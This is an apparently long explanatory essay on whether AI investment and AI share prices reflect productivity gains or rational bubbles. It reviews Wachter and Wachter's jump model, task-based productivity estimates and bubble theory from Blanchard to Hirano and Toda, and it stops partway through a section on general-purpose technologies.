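Before the first jump, the AI sector produces 3.1% of output. The GDP gains are increases in the level of output by about 2030, on top of ordinary growth. The moderate gain averages 0.8% a year over seven years. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter compared this to the information technology boom of the 1990s. She also said the model understates the gains in one respect, because it leaves out any benefit to other industries from cheaper AI.

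The probability-weighted average of the three gains is about 26%, and more than half of it comes from the singularity scenario. The average depends heavily on the assumed 50% chance of a jump in each of the two years. If that chance were 10%, the moderate scenario would have a probability of 81% and the average gain would be 8.5%. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, treats the moderate scenario as the most useful for decisions and the other two as tail scenarios. Wachter and Wachter give those two a combined probability of 75%, but their only evidence for that number is the wide disagreement among forecasters.

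In the moderate scenario, investment settles at $441 billion a year, about 60% below the estimate for 2027. It falls this far even though managers were right about the first jump in productivity, because they need to invest less once their capital has caught up with it. The drop may be larger if they have been preparing for another jump. A 50% chance of one raises the capital they want from $1.67 trillion to $2.97 trillion. If no jump comes and the odds fall, they want only $1.76 trillion, so about 40% of what they would have built is surplus. Investment could therefore collapse without a bubble or any mistake about the odds.

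The probabilities in the table add up to 100%, so they exclude the possibility that the first jump never happened, which is the most important case for anyone worried about a bubble. On the call, Jessica Wachter said that something worse than the moderate scenario was unlikely but possible.

### Why a 50% chance cannot last

If there is a chance *p* of a jump every year, productivity grows on average by $p(e^{\xi}-1)$ a year. Once capital has adjusted, profits are proportional to productivity, so expected profits grow at the same rate. The present value of a firm that earns *C* next year is then

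$$\frac{C}{1+r}\left[1 + \frac{1+p(e^{\xi}-1)}{1+r} + \left(\frac{1+p(e^{\xi}-1)}{1+r}\right)^2 + \dots\right]$$

Each term is the one before it multiplied by the same fraction. The sum is finite only if that fraction is below one, which requires

$$r > p\,(e^{\xi}-1)$$

If growth continues forever, the discount rate must exceed the expected growth rate, even when growth comes in jumps. A 50% chance each year that productivity jumps by a factor of 2.69 implies expected growth of about 85% a year, well above the 15% return that Wachter and Wachter require on AI capital. The model works with two such years, which multiply expected productivity by 3.4, but twenty would multiply it by about 200,000. At a 15% return, the highest chance of a jump that can last forever is just under 9% a year.

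To choose a chance for the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter return to the 7% yearly dividend growth that they inferred from the S&P 500's 1.06% yield and an 8% required return. They assume that AI productivity grows at the same average rate. Since each jump adds 169%,

$$p = \frac{0.07}{1.69} \approx 0.04$$

A 4% yearly chance of a jump gives expected growth of about 6.8% a year in the AI sector, but that growth comes in rare jumps. In the moderate scenario, 44% of 10,000 simulated paths to 2050 contained no further jump. The average GDP gain by 2050 was 30%, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 5% and 58%. In the singularity scenario, the average gain was 231%.

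The 4% estimate has several problems. If companies return as much through buybacks as through dividends, the required growth drops to about 5.9% and the chance of a jump to 3.5%. The index also includes banks, retailers and drug companies. Suppose AI firms make up 40% of its value and dividends elsewhere grow by 2% a year. AI dividends would then have to grow by 14.5% a year to bring the average to 7%, and the implied chance of a jump would be 8.6%, close to the highest the model allows. The paper argues that dividends are what shareholders receive after all investment, so there is no need to divide each company's value between AI and its other businesses. This avoids a difficult calculation, but it doesn't show that AI is the source of the growth.

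A more basic problem is that the calculation assumes the index is correctly priced. A bubble in share prices would lower the dividend yield and make the inferred growth too high. The 4% is therefore not evidence that the market's valuation is reasonable.

### Effects on interest rates and required returns

People who expect to be richer later have less reason to save, so lenders can demand a higher interest rate. Wachter and Wachter estimate the effect on the risk-free rate (the return on a loan certain to be repaid) and on the equity premium (the extra return investors require for holding shares). In the results below, households are moderately risk-averse (a coefficient of 3), and the chance of a jump is 4% a year.

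| Size of the AI sector | Risk-free rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| No AI jumps | 3.63% | 0.39% |
| Moderate scenario | 3.81% | 0.42% |
| Transformative scenario | 4.00% | 0.55% |
| Singularity scenario | 4.18% | 1.00% |
| AI is the whole economy | 4.16% | 3.53% |

Because shares pay the most when households are already rich, the premium rises by approximately

$$p\,(e^{\xi_b}-1)(1-e^{-\gamma\xi_b})$$

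where $\gamma$ is risk aversion and $\xi_b$ is the jump in total consumption, in logarithms. If AI is the whole economy, a jump raises consumption by 93% and makes an extra dollar worth 86% less to the household. Multiplying 0.04 by 0.93 and 0.86 gives 3.2 percentage points. If AI is only 8% of the economy, the same jump raises consumption by about 5%, and the premium barely changes.

The three-point increase used earlier for the $1.5 trillion company applies only to the last row. At the AI shares the model predicts for 2030, the increase is between 0.03 and 0.6 points. The levels in the table are much less reliable than the changes. The 0.39% premium without AI is far below the 5% that the same authors use to interpret the S&P 500.

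Government bond yields may rise by less than the risk-free rate, because faster growth makes public debt easier to repay. Wachter and Wachter think the lower default risk could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the increase in the United States.

### Whether managers' beliefs are right

If their AI spending is rational, managers must believe in a 2.7-fold increase in productivity. An audience member on The Capitol Forum's call asked whether the paper assumes this rationality, and Jessica Wachter agreed that it does. She defended the assumption on the grounds that the largest American companies have invested quite successfully over the past 20 years or so. The interviewer disagreed, citing Meta's spending on the metaverse, its virtual-reality project. Managers who expected a government rescue might also invest with less confidence in the technology, a possibility the model leaves out.

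During the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers wanted at the time, and anyone using the same method would have mistaken their optimism for a jump in productivity. Jessica Wachter accepts the comparison with AI but warns against reading too much into it, since companies can also invest too little. In their slides, Wachter and Wachter call the implied factor an upper bound on the true gain, but their paper lists reasons why it could be too low, including cautious managers and monopolists who hold back supply to keep prices high.

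Wachter and Wachter also argue that their figures are modest compared with what AI executives predict. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described a data centre containing millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel laureate and working at many times human speed. They interpret this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion. Adding that much output would take about three more jumps, one more than in the singularity scenario. But Amodei runs a company that has to raise money, so his forecast is weak evidence that the 2.7 figure is cautious.

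Some of the spending doesn't reflect the spenders' own forecasts of productivity. The $285 billion estimate for Amazon in 2027 rests partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use several gigawatts of its chips. Amazon's managers might invest because they trust these contracts, whatever they think about productivity. Both companies depend on investors for much of their money, so high valuations can help pay for the investment that Wachter and Wachter treat as evidence of productivity.

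Even if the managers are right about productivity, their investment doesn't justify today's share prices. In the model, firms invest until the next data centre earns only its user cost. Jessica Wachter said on the call that the results assume no monopoly profits. She said strong competition is "maybe not great for the stock price".

### Races to win the whole market

AI firms may be overspending in the kind of winner-take-all race described earlier. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, attributes much of today's AI investment to firms' hopes of being among the first whose products customers adopt. Wachter and Wachter accept that such a race would make their estimate too high. To test how much it matters, they suppose that each company expects to be the sole survivor, and repeat the calculation for each one:

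| | 2022 investment | 2024–2027 investment | Implied factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $64 billion | $700 billion | 2.0 |
| Meta | $31 billion | $441 billion | 2.5 |
| Alphabet | $31 billion | $579 billion | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | $24 billion | $534 billion | 3.6 |
| Oracle | $5 billion | $198 billion | 6.1 |

They conclude that the implied jump is large even for individual firms. But the group's 2.7 is the average of these five factors, weighted by each firm's 2022 investment, so at least one of them had to be 2.7 or higher.

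Firms may also invest because they hope to take customers from rivals, and the calculation cannot distinguish this from higher productivity. Suppose two firms each own $100 billion of equipment and share a market that needs $200 billion of equipment in total. Productivity does not change, but each firm expects the other to fail and builds up to $200 billion. The calculation would show that productivity had doubled at both firms, although half of the equipment was surplus.

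*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the race between AI developers may involve too little investment. Holding rivals' strategies fixed, a planner acting for society would value a small improvement in a model's capability 17% more than the firm that makes it. In a simulated game about when to release new models, the planner releases them more often than competing firms do, while a cartel maximising the firms' combined profits releases them less often. The finding is therefore compatible with losses for shareholders. It also covers only AI models, and the market for data centres could work differently.

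### Estimates built up from tasks

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024; abstract reproduced by The Living Library), MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity by looking at the people who use it. He used Hulten's theorem, under which a technology's effect on total productivity is approximately the share of the economy it affects multiplied by the average cost saving there. Acemoglu wrote in Fortune (2024) that AI could meaningfully affect only about 4.6% of American tasks within a decade. With an average saving of about 14%, that gives his upper limit of a 0.66% gain in total productivity over ten years.

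The moderate scenario's 5.4% is eight times Acemoglu's estimate, partly because it includes output from new data centres. Acemoglu estimated total factor productivity, the extra output from the same labour and capital. Excluding the new capital, a 93% rise in a sector that produces 3.1% of output adds 2.9% to GDP, which is still more than four times Acemoglu's estimate.

Acemoglu's figure would be very bad news for the companies building data centres. A saving of 0.66% of American GDP is worth about $210 billion a year. In the moderate scenario in Wachter and Wachter's slides, the AI sector's yearly output rises by about $1.3 trillion, from $720 billion to $2,040 billion. The companies also sell abroad and sell much besides AI, but American customers who saved only $210 billion a year could hardly provide most of that increase.

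Acemoglu's estimate dates from 2024, and newer ones are mostly higher. Much of the difference comes from the choice of inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows this by comparing Acemoglu with Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula and got a very different result. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic used data on how people work with its Claude models to estimate a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year, or 7% to 20% over a decade.

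Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, allowed for continued improvement in the models. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks without AI or with one of 13 language models. Each year of progress in the models cut task time by about 8%. Merali put these results into Acemoglu's framework and estimated that AI could raise American productivity by about 20% over ten years. That would be worth about $6 trillion a year, easily enough to pay for the moderate scenario.

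The experiment is a better guide to short analytical tasks than to whole jobs. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and the gains were much smaller when people had to use several tools. But participants had only ordinary chatbots with limited access to tools, so AI agents that can operate software themselves might do better.

Acemoglu has revised his view of AI's technical progress more than his view of its effects. The revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that he said in an October 2026 interview that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected, but that firms were still slow to adopt them. In a July 2026 essay, translated in Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he still expected AI to be able to replace less than 5% of work completely within ten years.

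Productivity statistics have not settled the disagreement. American labour productivity has recently grown by about 2.5% a year, but CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that the apparent technology boom disappears when the data are adjusted for the business cycle. Executives report larger gains from AI. According to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, they attributed an average increase in labour productivity of 1.8% to AI investment in 2025 and expected 3.0% in 2026. These are the executives' own estimates, and most of the surveyed companies are small or medium-sized.

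## When rational investors can hold an overpriced asset

A share can be overpriced even if nobody has misjudged the profits from AI. In the earlier example of a $60 share with a fundamental value of $50, every buyer knew about the $10 bubble and still earned the required 8%, because somebody else always paid more. The example assumed that such buyers would keep coming, but whether they can depends on how fast their incomes grow, what else they could do with their savings, and how much the share pays out.

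### Why a known end date rules out a bubble

Suppose everyone knows that a share paying $4 a year forever will trade for the last time in year 30. Whoever buys it then has to keep it and collect the dividends, which are worth $50 at a discount rate of 8%, so nobody will pay more than $50. A buyer in year 29 can therefore expect a $4 dividend and a resale price of $50. Discounted by one year, that $54 is worth $50, which is the most she will pay. The same reasoning fixes the price at $50 in every earlier year back to the present. This argument, called backward induction, holds even if the last trade is 3,000 years away.

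A known ceiling on the price also rules out a rational bubble. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of AI agents trading in an asset market, uses an asset with a fundamental value of 60 and an interest rate of 5%. In theory, the price could exceed 60 by a rational bubble that grows 5% each period. But the market has a maximum price of 1,000, and once traders know this, the only rational price is 60, because the bubble cannot keep growing.

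Removing the end date is not enough to make a bubble possible. If the same people trade with each other for ever, at least one of them must hold the share again and again. Her wealth then grows without limit and she never spends it. *Why Bubbles Occur* calls such a person the "ultimate fool". No rational investor would accept this role, because she would be better off selling some of the share and consuming more.

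### Blanchard's bursting bubble

In 1979 the economist Olivier Blanchard considered bubbles that might burst at any time. Suppose a bubble of size *b* survives the year with probability *q* and otherwise drops to zero. Investors who want an average return of *r* will hold it only if its size after a year of survival, *b′*, satisfies

$$q\,b' = (1+r)\,b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{b'}{b} - 1 = \frac{1+r}{q} - 1$$

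The risk of a crash means the bubble must grow faster while it lasts, because the gains in good years have to offset the loss in a crash. If *r* is 8% and *q* is 0.9, the bubble must grow by 1.08/0.9 − 1, or 20% a year. Investors who dislike risk would demand faster growth.

The table starts with a bubble worth 5% of GDP in an economy that grows 5% a year. For the United States, 5% of GDP is about $1.6 trillion, slightly more than Anthropic's valuation when it went public.

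| Yearly chance of survival | Growth while it survives | Years until it equals GDP | Chance of lasting that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 106 | 100% |
| 95% | 13.7% | 38 | 14% |
| 90% | 20% | 22 | 9% |
| 80% | 35% | 12 | 7% |

If the bubble has a 90% chance of surviving each year, it grows about 14% faster than the economy while it lasts and equals GDP after about 22 years. It will probably burst long before then, but rational investors can't ignore the 9% chance that it reaches an impossible size, because that chance rewards them for bearing the risk of a crash. The savings of future buyers limit how high the price can go, and if investors know about that limit, the bubble can't start.

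To stay affordable, a bubble with a constant chance of bursting can't grow faster than the economy, even in the years when it survives:

$$\frac{1+r}{q} \le 1+g$$

With growth of 5% and a 90% chance that the bubble survives, *r* would have to be −5.5% or lower, whereas a bubble that was certain to survive could exist at any *r* up to 5%. In both cases, investors must accept a low return, which they will do only if their alternatives are poor.

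### Who buys the asset in an overlapping-generations model

In 1958, Paul Samuelson described an economy in which investors have poor alternatives and never run out of buyers. In his overlapping-generations model, people live for two periods, and a new cohort is born in each period. Hirano and Toda (2024), in *Bubble economics*, work through a version in which each person receives *a* units of a perishable good when young and *b* units when old. Suppose *a* is 100, *b* is 20, and people care equally about both halves of life. The young would like to save, but they can't lend to the old, who won't be alive to repay them.

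Now give the old a piece of paper that pays nothing. If every young person buys it for 40 and sells it for 40 in old age, each consumes 60 in both periods instead of 100 and then 20. The paper's fundamental value is zero, so the whole price is a bubble, and everyone is better off for it. With a weight *β* on consumption in old age, the highest price that can last is

$$P = \beta a - (1-\beta)b$$

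Without the paper, the young would be willing to save even if they got back only 20 cents for each dollar, an interest rate of −80% over a generation. The paper returns 0%. If people received 100 in old age too, they would have no reason to save, and the price would be zero. So a bubble can exist only if people want to save so much that, without it, the interest rate would be below the economy's growth rate.

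The model allows more than one price path. The paper could be worthless in every period, because nobody will buy it if they expect no one to buy it later. It could also start at 20 and fall to 6.7 and then 1.5, because the young would accept those losses. But it can't start at 45, because the next price would have to be 90, and no later price would persuade the young to pay that much.

In 1987 Philippe Weil added the risk of a crash. If the paper has a 90% chance of keeping its value from one generation to the next, the young in this example pay about 37 for it. At 50% they pay 20, and at 20% or less they pay nothing. The crash can happen without bad news about the paper, which never paid any income. The young stop buying because they expect the next generation not to buy, and that makes the paper worthless. Weil assigns a probability to this change of expectations but does not explain when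 it happens.

People who live forever can also sustain a bubble if they can't borrow freely. In a 1980 model by Truman Bewley, two people take turns being rich and poor. The poor one sells the asset to get through a bad period, and the rich one buys it to sell when their own bad period comes. Each can find a buyer when poor, and both would pay for an asset without dividends because selling it raises money they can't freely borrow.

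### Tirole's model with productive capital

Tirole (1985), in *Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations*, let the young invest in productive capital as well. His results depend on the interest rate the economy would settle at without a bubble. If that rate is above the growth rate, any bubble would outgrow the economy, so none can exist. If it is positive but below the growth rate, many bubbles are possible. The largest keeps pace with the economy and raises the interest rate to the growth rate. Smaller ones grow more slowly than the economy and eventually become insignificant relative to it.

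The interest rate rises because money spent on the bubble doesn't go into capital, and scarcer capital earns more. Suppose capital receives a quarter of output, the young save half their wages, capital wears out within a generation and the population is constant. Under Hirano and Toda's formulas for this case, the largest lasting bubble cuts the capital stock by 42% and output by 13%. Yet consumption rises by 5%, because the economy had been using too much output to replace capital that added little.

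This model describes AI poorly, because high share prices have come with record investment. Hirano and Toda make the same objection about the internet boom of the 1990s. In other models, a bubble helps investment. For example, entrepreneurs with no good projects hold the overpriced asset and sell it when a project comes along, which gives them more to invest.

Tirole's bubble also needs the asset to be in limited supply. An overpriced asset sells for more than its future payments are worth, so everyone has a reason to create copies or to sell it short (sell borrowed units and buy them back later). Tirole assumes that nobody can do either. He warns that a bubble across the stock market would create "a tremendous incentive to create new firms", because founders could sell shares at prices that included a bubble on top of the firms' real prospects.

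### Why lasting dividends exclude a bubble

Shares differ from the paper money in Samuelson's model because they pay dividends. Santos and Woodford (1995) proved in *Rational Asset Pricing Bubbles* that this makes bubbles much harder to sustain. If the present value of all future income in the economy is finite, an asset in positive supply must sell at its fundamental value. Their proof allows for uncertainty, borrowing limits and incomplete financial markets, though some versions of the result also require people to be sufficiently impatient.

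A simple case shows why. Over time, people spend their income plus the value of the assets they start with. Adding everyone up, the present value of total spending equals the present value of total income plus the asset's price. But people together can consume only their income and the dividends. Therefore

$$\text{PV(income)} + P = \text{PV(income)} + \text{PV(dividends)}$$

If the present value of income is finite, it cancels, and the price equals the present value of dividends. A bubble is possible only if the present value of income is infinite, which happens when income grows at least as fast as investors discount it. This condition is closely related to Tirole's comparison of the interest rate with the growth rate.

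Now suppose the asset's dividends never fall below 1% of the economy's income. A bubble requires the present value of that income to be infinite, but then the present value of the dividends would also be infinite and nobody could buy the asset. So an asset whose dividends remain a non-negligible share of the economy's income can't have a rational bubble. Such an asset also prevents bubbles on other assets in positive supply, including Samuelson's paper, because its finite price implies that the economy's income has a finite present value.

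Santos and Woodford conclude that the conditions for bubbles are "relatively fragile". They cite Abel and colleagues (1989), who found that in several rich countries the income from capital consistently exceeded investment by a significant share of output. If that surplus lasts and owners can trade claims to it, rational bubbles are impossible.

In Tirole's model, a bubble can exist even if total dividends grow as fast as output, provided that most future dividends come from assets that don't exist yet. Investors today can't buy next century's paintings or shares in companies that nobody has founded.

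### A test based on the dividend yield

Luigi Montrucchio derived a simpler test in 2004 for an economy without overall uncertainty. Rearranging the one-year pricing rule gives

$$\frac{P_t}{1+r} = \frac{P_{t-1}}{1 + D_t/P_t}$$

Each year, the present value of the resale price shrinks by a factor of one plus the dividend yield. If the yield stays at 2%, the present value falls by about 2% a year toward zero, so there is no bubble. A bubble exists only if the yield falls fast enough that the sum of all future yields is finite.

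A very low yield is therefore not evidence of a rational bubble. The S&P 500's 1.06% yield in May 2026 would be consistent with no bubble if it lasted for ever. If it instead halved every 20 years for ever, about 73% of the price would be a bubble. After ten years the yields would be 1.06% and 0.75%, a difference that could easily have other causes. Past data cannot establish how the yield will behave in the distant future.

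### When a bubble is unavoidable

In a steady state, prices and dividends grow together, so the yield is constant and shares can't have a rational bubble. Hirano and Toda (2023), in *Bubble Necessity Theorem*, looked at unbalanced growth instead, and found economies in which a bubble on a dividend-paying asset has to exist. Their condition is

$$R < G_d < G$$

*G* is the long-run growth factor of the economy, so 1.04 means growth of 4% per period, and *G<sub>d</sub>* is the growth factor of the asset's dividends. *R* is one plus the long-run interest rate that would prevail if people could not trade the asset. In words, dividends must grow more slowly than the economy but faster than that hypothetical interest rate.

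Suppose the interest rate would be 1% without the asset, dividends grow by 2% and incomes grow by 4%. If the asset sold at its fundamental value, its price would grow by 2% in the long run, like its dividends. Incomes would grow faster, so the asset would become a negligible part of savings, and the interest rate would approach 1%. But dividends that grow by 2% and are discounted at 1% have an infinite present value, so the asset can't sell at its fundamental value. Hirano and Toda also prove that an equilibrium exists, so that equilibrium must have a bubble. The bubble remains a significant part of the economy because savers need somewhere to put their money.

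They give a stock market example in which workers save a fixed fraction of their wages and buy all the shares with it. Share prices therefore follow wages, while dividends follow the income from capital. If capital grows faster than labour and the two are hard to substitute for each other, wages take a growing share of income. Prices then outrun dividends and there is a bubble. The exact condition is

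$$(\sigma - 1)(G_K - G_L) < 0$$

where *G<sub>K</sub>* and *G<sub>L</sub>* are the growth factors of capital and labour. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily firms can replace one with the other, and most estimates put it below one.

AI might raise *σ*. If machines can readily do people's work, *σ* is above one, fast growth of capital shifts income from wages to dividends, and this model has no bubble. The model also predicts that the price-dividend ratio will fall towards zero, which Hirano and Toda consider unrealistic, so it is not a good forecast of AI share prices. But it shows that mass automation and a rational bubble don't naturally go together. Hirano, Kishi and Toda have since modelled bubbles during the spread of a general-purpose technology.

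### The correction to Tirole's result

Tirole had already claimed that a bubble could be unavoidable. His model satisfies the same inequality when the economy is growing, the dividend is constant and the interest rate without a bubble is negative. He stated that no equilibrium without a bubble could exist in that case. About 40 years later, Pham and Toda (2026) showed in *Comment on 'Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations'* that his claim was wrong.

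In Pham and Toda's counterexample, the economy starts with very little capital, so wages are low. The young spend much of their small savings on the dividend-paying asset, which leaves less for capital and makes the next generation's wages lower still. Capital per person shrinks towards zero and its return rises without limit. At such high interest rates there is no bubble. They compare this to Spain in the 16th and 17th centuries, when silver from the Americas paid for imports and domestic manufacturing declined. Tirole had assumed that once the asset became small, the interest rate would return to its usual level without a bubble.

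His conclusion holds if the economy starts with enough capital and the dividends are small enough. The correction doesn't affect his results on assets that pay no dividends, which are the results most later work used. It also doesn't contradict Hirano and Toda's theorem, because their version for an economy with capital assumes that the capital stock doesn't shrink to zero.

### Worthless paper and company shares

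These results imply that bubbles in shares are quite different from bubbles in money-like assets. An asset that pays nothing, such as a typical cryptocurrency, can always be worthless, so its price depends entirely on the belief that others will accept it and can collapse as soon as that belief changes. A share with a bubble still has its fundamental value. Where Hirano and Toda's inequality holds, the economy has no equilibrium without the bubble, so it can't burst just because investors lose confidence in one another; that would take a change in expected long-run growth. Hirano and Toda suggest that Japan's 1980s boom may have ended this way, when people stopped believing in the country's future dominance.

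*Why Bubbles Occur* describes some evidence against rational bubbles on assets that pay their owners. Giglio and colleagues (2016) studied homes in Britain and Singapore, where some buyers get a lease lasting hundreds of years and others own the home outright. A lease can't have a rational bubble because it has an end date. If outright ownership had one, homes owned outright should have cost noticeably more than leased ones, but the prices were the same, even during the housing boom of the mid-2000s. The test covers only housing, but it casts doubt on the idea that investors treat a very long horizon differently from an infinite one.

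### The dispute over Miao and Wang's model

In 2018 Jianjun Miao and Pengfei Wang published what they called a theory of rational stock price bubbles. Firms in their model get investment opportunities at random and can borrow only in proportion to their own market value. That value is

$$V = QK + B$$

where *K* is the firm's capital, *Q* is the value of a unit of capital, and *B* is an extra amount that Miao and Wang call the bubble. If investors believe *B* is positive, the firm can borrow more, invest more and pay higher dividends, which supports the higher price. If they believe it is zero, it is zero.

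Hirano and Toda (2024), in *Rational Bubbles*, proved that Miao and Wang's model contains no rational bubble. The core of their argument can be shown with a share that has a constant price of $100 and pays a constant dividend of $5. Its return is 5%, and $5 a year discounted at 5% is worth exactly $100, so the price equals the fundamental value. They counted 68 theoretical papers that had cited Miao and Wang's work as being about rational bubbles. Their published comment, *Toward Bubble Clarity*, describes the model as having several equilibria, all with prices equal to fundamental value.

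Miao and Wang (2025), in *Responses to “Toward Bubble Clarity”*, replied that the dispute was about words and that nobody had found an error in their model. They accept that it has no rational bubble under the traditional definition, but consider that definition too narrow. In their model, *B* makes borrowing easier, so investors will hold it even though it grows more slowly than the discount rate. They argue that money has value for a similar reason, and suggest calling *B* a "liquidity-based rational bubble". Hirano and Toda answered in *Cry Wine and Sell Vinegar* that Miao and Wang had long advertised their work as about rational bubbles in the ordinary sense.

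Hirano and Toda are right by the definition used here, because the price equals the present value of dividends. But Miao and Wang's mechanism is relevant to AI. A company with a high valuation can raise money cheaply and invest it, which may produce some of the profit that justifies the valuation. If investors lost faith, both the price and the later dividends would fall. This would look like a bursting bubble even though the shares had never sold above their fundamental value.

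### Which conditions AI shares could meet

AI companies have no fixed end date, and new savers keep entering the stock market, so backward induction doesn't immediately rule out a bubble in their shares. The return investors require is a bigger obstacle. Wachter and Wachter put it at about 8% a year after inflation for American shares, and no rich economy has sustained growth that fast. Inflation-protected government bonds yielded only 2.7%, which is much closer to growth rates. But the economy's future income is risky, so a safe interest rate below the growth rate wouldn't alone make the present value of that income infinite.

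The supply of AI shares can grow. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling new shares, founders can start more AI companies, and traders can sell listed shares short. Each of these makes a bubble harder to sustain, although new shares in one company are not perfect substitutes for shares in another.

The condition on dividends is the hardest to reconcile with the usual case for AI. Many AI companies pay little or nothing today, but a rational bubble requires their dividends to become negligible relative to their share prices in the long run. Investors who expect these companies to capture a large and lasting share of the economy's income are predicting the opposite. If they are right, the high prices may be fundamental value. Otherwise, the shares are overpriced because of a mistaken forecast. A rational bubble would fit better with a future in which AI enriches workers and new companies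 while the dividends of today's AI companies fall behind.

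## Stock bubbles during the spread of a new technology

Hirano and colleagues modelled an economy in which share prices temporarily grow faster than dividends while a general-purpose technology spreads. Such a technology, like electricity or the internet, keeps improving, reaches most of the economy and leads to further inventions. They proved that, under certain conditions, share prices must contain a rational bubble during this phase, even though every investor knows the bubble will eventually vanish.

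### An economy that will change at an unknown date

Their simplest version has overlapping generations who live for two periods. The young receive an income *e*, and the old live off the shares they bought when young. A single asset stands for the whole stock market and pays a dividend *D*. People's preferences are such that the young always save the same fraction *β* of their income, whatever return they expect. They put all of it into shares, so the price *Q* is

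$$Q_t = \beta e_t$$

Share prices therefore follow the incomes of the people who buy them. If incomes grow by 5% a period and dividends by 2%, the price-dividend ratio rises by 2.9% a period and doubles in about 24 periods. If the dividend yield starts at 4%, shareholders initially earn about 9.2% a period, including 5 points from the rising price. After 48 periods, the yield has fallen to 1% and the total return to 6%, with 5 points still coming from the rising price. In 1990, the economist Kazuo Ueda similarly argued that if Japanese share prices contained a bubble, the dividend yield would approach zero and capital gains would provide nearly all of the return.

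This unbalanced growth continues from one period to the next with probability *π*. Otherwise the economy switches permanently to balanced growth, with incomes and dividends growing at the same rate. The dividend yield is then constant, so the bubble is gone. Nobody knows when the switch will come. If they did, backward induction would rule out a bubble from the start.

### The two conditions for a bubble

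An old shareholder's payoff is the dividend plus the resale price, Π = *Q* + *D*. The superscript *u* marks values at date *t* if unbalanced growth is still going on, and *b* marks values if the switch comes at exactly that date. Risk aversion, *γ*, measures how much more an extra dollar matters to someone who is poorer. According to Theorem 1, shares contain a bubble during unbalanced growth exactly when both of these sums are finite:

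$$\sum_{t\ge 1} \frac{D_t^u}{Q_t^u} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t\ge 1}\left(\Pi_t^b/\Pi_t^u\right)^{1-\gamma}$$

The sum on the left adds up the dividend yields along a boom that never ends, as in Montrucchio's test. In the example, the yield starts at 4% and is multiplied by 1.02/1.05 each period, so the sum is 0.04/(1 − 1.02/1.05) = 1.4. If dividends grew as fast as incomes, the yield would stay at 4% and the sum would be infinite.

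The sum on the right depends on how bad the crash is. Suppose a switch in period 1 would leave shareholders with half the payoff they would otherwise have received, a switch in period 2 with a quarter, and so on, halving each time. Whether the sum is finite then depends on risk aversion:

| Risk aversion *γ* | First four terms | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71, 0.50, 0.35, 0.25 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | infinite |
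| 3 | 4, 16, 64, 256 | infinite |

A bubble cannot exist at *γ* = 1 because almost none of the asset's value depends on resale in the distant future. Old people in this economy live entirely off their shares, so a crash makes them poorer and each remaining dollar more valuable to them. At *γ* = 1, if the payoff halves, each dollar of it is worth twice as much to them. The crash outcome therefore accounts for the same share of the asset's value however deep the crash is. If the boom has a 90% chance of continuing each period, 90% of the value depends on its lasting one more period, 81% on its lasting two more, and the share keeps shrinking toward zero.

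At *γ* = 0.5, the extra value of each dollar in a crash makes up for only part of the loss, so the crash accounts for less of what investors pay for as it becomes more severe. Continuation of the boom accounts for 92.7% of the value in the first period, 97.3% in the fourth and 99.7% in the tenth. These percentages approach 100% so quickly that their product does not shrink to zero. A bubble expected to collapse completely can therefore survive only if the collapse would be worse the later it came.

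For a bubble to occur, people must also learn something new from the switch. If they always knew their incomes and dividends one period ahead, there would be no bubble in this economy.

### Duration, existence and size

The survival probability *π* doesn't appear in either condition. The price in this model is always *βe*, so there is only one equilibrium, and if both sums are finite, it has a bubble for any *π* between zero and one. The bubble can burst only when the economy switches to balanced growth. In Weil's model of worthless paper, by contrast, no one will buy the paper if the chance of a crash is high enough.

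The survival probability does determine how long the bubble is likely to last, and it also has a large effect on the bubble's size. The proof of Theorem 1 implies that the bubble's share of the price is

$$\frac{B_0}{Q_0} = \prod_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{1+D_t^u/Q_t^u}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\left(\Pi_t^b/\Pi_t^u\right)^{1-\gamma}}$$

For the example with *γ* = 0.5, this gives:

| Chance that the boom survives each period | Average time until the switch | Bubble as a share of the price |
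|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 periods | 24% |
| 90% | 10 periods | 19% |
| 50% | 2 periods | 3% |
| 10% | 1.1 periods | under 0.001% |

The theorem guarantees a bubble in every row, but nobody would notice the one in the last row. Proving that a bubble exists therefore does not show that it explains a high share price.

### Research, new firms and uneven spillovers

In the full model, growth comes from research. Firms produce final output from a knowledge-intensive good and unskilled labour. The knowledge-intensive good has *n* components, each made by a different firm with a patent or a trade secret, and each firm pays out its monopoly profit as dividends. Skilled workers either make components or do research. A researcher founds *an* new firms, where *a* measures research productivity, and sells their shares to the young. If both jobs exist, they must pay equally well:

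$$a\,n_t\,Q_t = w_t$$

where *w* is the skilled wage. The number of firms also measures accumulated knowledge, so each discovery makes the next one easier.

Knowledge raises the productivity of both inputs, in proportion to $n^{\xi}$ for the knowledge-intensive good and $n^{\lambda}$ for unskilled labour. During unbalanced growth, $\xi$ is larger than $\lambda$. Hirano and colleagues give the example of a frontier AI model that helps researchers and programmers before it helps people in routine jobs. Once the technology matures, both exponents take the same, lower value.

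The knowledge-intensive good and unskilled labour are hard to substitute for each other, so as the good becomes plentiful, unskilled labour becomes the bottleneck and its wages make up a growing share of output. Unskilled workers save part of those wages by buying shares. Skilled workers move from production into research, and profits fall relative to share prices.

Theorem 2 states the conditions on technology:

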